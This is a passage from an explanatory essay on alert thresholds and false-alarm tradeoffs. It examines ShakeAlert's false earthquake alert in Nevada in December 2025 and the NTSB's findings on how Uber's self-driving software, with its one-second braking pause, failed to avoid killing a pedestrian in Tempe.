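A user with r = 100 should accept nearly four false alerts in five, because acting on them prevents 80% of the loss instead of 28%. Taking cover under a desk takes a few seconds and may prevent a serious injury, so most people probably have a high r. A printing firm that loses $200 by stopping its presses and $1,000 if they jam has an r of 5, and gains little from acting on a 5% chance of a jam. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of damage is above 1/r, which is 1% for the first user and 20% for the printer. Minson and colleagues doubt that alerts suit nuclear power plants, where an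 emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

Lower thresholds also give earlier alerts. As a large earthquake grows, the system's magnitude estimate rises, and the area where it predicts light shaking expands sooner than the area where it predicts moderate shaking. In McGuire and colleagues' replay of a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Japan, alerting at predicted light shaking gave some places with strong shaking 20 to 40 seconds of warning, while alerting at predicted moderate shaking gave at most 15 to 20 seconds. In *How low should we alert?*, Saunders, Minson and Baltay (2022) found that the thresholds that best balanced missed and precautionary alerts also maximised warning times.

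Californians already receive many precautionary alerts. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in June 2026, phones sounded as far away as Oakland and Concord, where people felt little shaking. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that the threshold for delivering an alert is only "weak" shaking.

The calculation assumes that people keep responding, however many false alerts they get. Minson and colleagues suggest that false alerts might serve as drills. But false alerts may also cause alarm fatigue, as bedside alarms seem to. McGuire and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand this risk well for earthquake alerts.

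Minson and colleagues' argument also doesn't show that ShakeAlert should require fewer stations. In their model, a false alert still comes from a real earthquake, which many recipients may feel or hear about. An alert for an earthquake that never happened could damage trust more.

### Five stations and three causes

ShakeAlert sent such an alert on 4 December 2025. Just after 8 a.m., it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, and people received instructions on their phones to drop, cover and hold on. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), created five minutes later, still described the earthquake, although it had no catalogue location or start time to compare with the alert. ShakeAlert's final message used data from five stations, one more than the minimum.

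There had been no earthquake. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (January 2026) explains the five signals, based on a preliminary analysis. Three stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in an urban area, picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

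The five stations' reports therefore had only three separate causes. A rule that required four independent causes would have prevented the alert, much as counting records instead of votes stopped forged invoices in the payment experiment. But the designer would have had to know beforehand which stations could fail together. In *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025), the director of Nevada's seismological laboratory says a faulty power system at one station played a role, and Angie Lux, a ShakeAlert scientist, adds that this station had caused data transmission problems. A list of shared communication links might have revealed the risk more easily than a list of instruments.

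Requiring separate links would also delay real alerts. If the software had to wait for a station 60 km farther away, P-waves would take another ten seconds to reach it, and the zone without warning would extend 35 km farther. Requiring six stations of any kind would also have stopped this alert. In the 40 km grid, that would take only 1.4 seconds longer than requiring four, but a communications fault that affected six stations would still cause a false alert.

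Other safeguards were unlikely to help. ShakeAlert has a second seismic program, FinDer, and its designers once built in an option to wait for both programs to agree, but Kohler and colleagues said this option was not in use in 2020. Both programs also read the same seismometers, so the same bad data could affect both. Satellite positioning stations send their data separately, but ShakeAlert uses their magnitude estimates only when they are at least 7. Raising the alert threshold to about magnitude 5.5, as McGuire and colleagues suggested, wouldn't have stopped an alert for magnitude 5.9 either.

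The Alert Pause didn't prevent distant alerts, because it only allows time for the magnitude estimate to change, and the estimate stayed at 5.9. Phones sounded alerts around Sacramento, 186 km from the supposed epicentre, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California*.

A stricter pause could require new stations to trigger before the alert spreads. In the 40 km grid, P-waves from a real earthquake would reach about ten stations within five seconds of reaching the fourth. If only five had triggered by then, that would be evidence against an earthquake. This rule would not slow nearby alerts, but it would need enough working stations in the area.

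### What followed the false alert

The USGS quickly cancelled the alert, but at least one television station had already reported the earthquake, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. Nobody knew at first how many phones had received the alert. Five members of Congress wrote to the USGS that it had confused emergency managers and the public, and asked what safeguards the system had (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom linked the incident to federal funding cuts, while the Department of the Interior said the cause was purely technical.

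ShakeAlert's operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations to prevent another false alert. This may have been sensible while they looked for the fault, but it left fewer stations to detect a real earthquake in an area where alerts were already slow.

Officials called it the first completely false alert since public warnings began in October 2019. Lux and colleagues had earlier counted one event without an earthquake, so the officials presumably meant the first to reach the public. MyShake said the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts over the same period. One false alert in just over six years is consistent with a long-term rate anywhere from about one a year to one every 240 years.

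This was also a single event in a sparse part of the network, and investigators identified the three causes only afterwards. It shows that a shared fault can cause a false alert despite the four-station rule, but not how often the rule has prevented false alerts from similar faults. The USGS could estimate that by searching its records for times when several stations triggered falsely at the same time but produced no alert.

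In January 2026, the USGS said that its existing controls had been "insufficient" and that it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, without giving up very fast alerts. It doesn't appear to have announced a finished fix since. *APPLES-to-APPLES* (Cochran, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that replay both anomalous signals and real earthquakes through another program for predicting shaking. Replaying the December signals with different rules would show which rules stop the false alert, and replaying real earthquakes would show how many seconds each rule delays an alert.

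Nevada may also get more stations. 2 News Nevada's *Nevada plan aims to bring earthquake early warnings to the state* reported in September 2026 that officials were planning a statewide ShakeAlert network. Closer stations would shorten the wait for the fourth station and give the software more neighbouring stations to check against. They would protect less against another communications fault if they all sent data through the same link in Reno.

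## The investigation of a self-driving car that paused to confirm a hazard

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 testing Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* names her as Elaine Herzberg. The car took a second to confirm the hazard, which was only 1.2 seconds away. Waiting for a fourth station delays an earthquake alert by about the same amount where stations are close together.

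According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and none of its sensors failed.

### How the car combined its sensors

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The software combined their data to track each object and label it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It gave some tracking methods priority over others and favoured the most recent observations, rather than taking a vote among the sensors.

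The label affected where the software predicted the object would go. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, which the software did not assume pedestrians would do. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

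### How changing labels erased the evidence

The software also used an object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, to predict its path. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software stopped using that history whenever the object's label changed. The table shows what happened as the car approached Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted movement |
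|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
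| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path (emergency recognised) |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path (pause ends) |
| 0 | 39 | | Impact |

The road's dimensions suggest that Herzberg walked about 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, or roughly 1.6 metres per second. Between 5.2 seconds before impact, when the software labelled her "other", and 4.2 seconds, when it labelled her "vehicle", she would have moved about 1.6 metres towards the car's lane. This movement was a warning whether the object was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. But each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell which way she was moving.

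CUSUM, the running total of evidence described earlier, also resets to zero, but only when the readings count against a hazard. Uber's software discarded its evidence even when an object's new label was as consistent with a collision as the old one.

The last change from "bicycle" to "other", 1.5 seconds before impact, led the software to treat Herzberg as stationary and plan to steer past her on the right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

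Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had kept the same label long enough to use a little history, yet it still predicted she would follow the left lane. Several seconds of steady sideways movement would have been much stronger evidence, but the software would still have had to give it enough weight to override its assumption about how vehicles and bicycles behave.

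### One second without emergency braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

When the software recognised an emergency, it held back emergency braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The human operator in the driver's seat could take over during that time. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

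If the hazard was still there after the pause, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within its two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

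The pause therefore applied only to hazards that the car could not avoid with ordinary braking, which were the ones that left the least time to spare. It also wasn't a reversible hold, because the software did not brake lightly while it checked.

The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to make errors. It objected to combining the pause with not braking hard when a collision was unavoidable, which removed protection the car could have provided.

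### What the pause cost

The next table is a calculation, not an NTSB finding. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. The calculation assumes Herzberg would still have been in the car's path when it arrived.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| One-second pause, then 7 m/s² at once | about 37 mph |
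| No pause, braking builds up at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| No pause, braking builds up at 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| No pause, 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |

With immediate full braking, the collision would have had about a fifth of the energy it actually had. The car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving Herzberg time to walk another 0.7 metres, and she might have been partly or wholly clear of the car. But Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have removed most of this benefit. With that limit, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, or roughly 30 mph if the build-up had started from the mild slowing already under way.

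Removing only the pause would probably have achieved even less. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about 27 metres to stop and had 22, so the software would have judged the collision unavoidable and begun its gradual slowdown one second earlier.

Recognising the hazard one second sooner would have made much more difference. At 2.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 42 metres from the point of collision, just far enough to stop even with braking that built up at 5 m/s³. The sensors had by then been detecting Herzberg for 3.4 seconds. Because the necessary braking was within Uber's limits, the software would not have classed the situation as an emergency, and the pause would never have begun.

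Under Uber's braking rules, the earlier loss of evidence therefore mattered more than the pause. The pause would have mattered more in a car that was allowed to brake as hard as it could. Police tests found that Uber's car could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard at 1.2 seconds, it would have stopped just short of Herzberg or, allowing for the time brakes need to respond, hit her at a very low speed.

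### The braking system that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems issued them.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, all consistent with the video. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Without any action by the driver, the car slowed enough in 17 variations for her to walk out of its path, and it hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

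Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so even a late response could have saved Herzberg if the car had braked promptly and hard. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The 20 variations also weren't a random sample, so 17 out of 20 isn't an estimate of the chance that she would have survived. The system's pedestrian detection was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives some independent support. The same model of Volvo either avoided hitting a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before the collision.

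### The operator who was supposed to take over

The pause gave the operator a second to take over, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She braked only after the car had hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor either the road or the software. The contributing factors included Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

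The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. IEEE Spectrum reported that it did, but the NTSB's final report contradicts this. An alert then would probably have made little difference, because the operator looked up about 0.2 seconds later. An alert while the label kept switching, from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, would have been more useful because she would have had time to brake. But such alerts might have been frequent, and operators might have learned to ignore them.

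This operator's problem was what the NTSB describes as automation complacency, rather than alarm fatigue. In automation complacency, people pay less attention to a system because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. A designer who relies on a person to confirm rare hazards therefore can't assume that the person will be as attentive as in a short test.

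### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber shortened the pause in stages and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and the braking could increase at up to 20 m/s³, four times the old limit. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on, with rules for which system had priority. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

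Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. In this simulation, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before that time. Because the new software contained many changes, the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause. That suggests the pause may have been unnecessary by then, but the company was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. At that speed, a car has more time to check a doubtful object and needs less distance to stop. The result doesn't show how often the car would have braked for no reason at 45 mph, the top speed in the Tempe tests.

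### Late and false braking in newer cars

Cars on sale today also involve a tradeoff between late braking and false braking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at 75 and 72 mph, killing three people. The cars were controlling their own steering and speed, and the drivers were supposed to watch the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked before the collisions.

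Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control doesn't slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stationary vehicles, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. Uber's pause delayed a response by one second, but Ford's rule prevents the cruise control from responding at all, however much evidence the sensors collect.

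The Ford's separate emergency braking system can act on stationary vehicles at high speed, but only if the combined radar and camera data detect them with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB it wouldn't expect current systems to reach that confidence in conditions like those of the two crashes. The threshold for collision warnings is lower, since radar alone can trigger one for a moving object. This makes sense because an unnecessary chime does less harm than unnecessary braking. As in Tempe, the NTSB blamed the crashes mainly on the drivers, one of whom was distracted and the other impaired and probably distracted.

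A recent federal standard for automatic emergency braking covers situations like these, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has moved to give manufacturers two more years to comply, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

The same regulator has also investigated false braking. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the regulator had about 300 reports of unexpected slowing when it opened the investigation. After Tesla updated its software in early 2022, new reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The regulator closed the case partly because it found little danger. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

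That finding suggests that an earlier response may be worth some mild false braking. It is weaker evidence about the violent manoeuvres that Uber feared. The number of reports also depends on how many drivers bother to complain, and we can't tell from it whether the updated software became slower to brake for real hazards.

### The crashes that a pause prevents

Crash investigations begin after someone is hurt, so they reveal hazards that a system missed or handled too late, but they don't count the crashes that a pause prevented. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of them, but the pause could have prevented crashes of this kind.

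To judge whether the pause was worthwhile, Uber would have needed to know how many of the emergencies its system detected were real and how often braking for a false one would have caused a collision. Suppose that one detected emergency in 1,000 was real, and that one needless emergency stop in 100 would have caused a rear-end collision. The pause would then have prevented about ten rear-end collisions for each real emergency in which it delayed braking. Even so, it might have done more harm than good if the ten collisions would only have dented bumpers and the real emergency involved a pedestrian.
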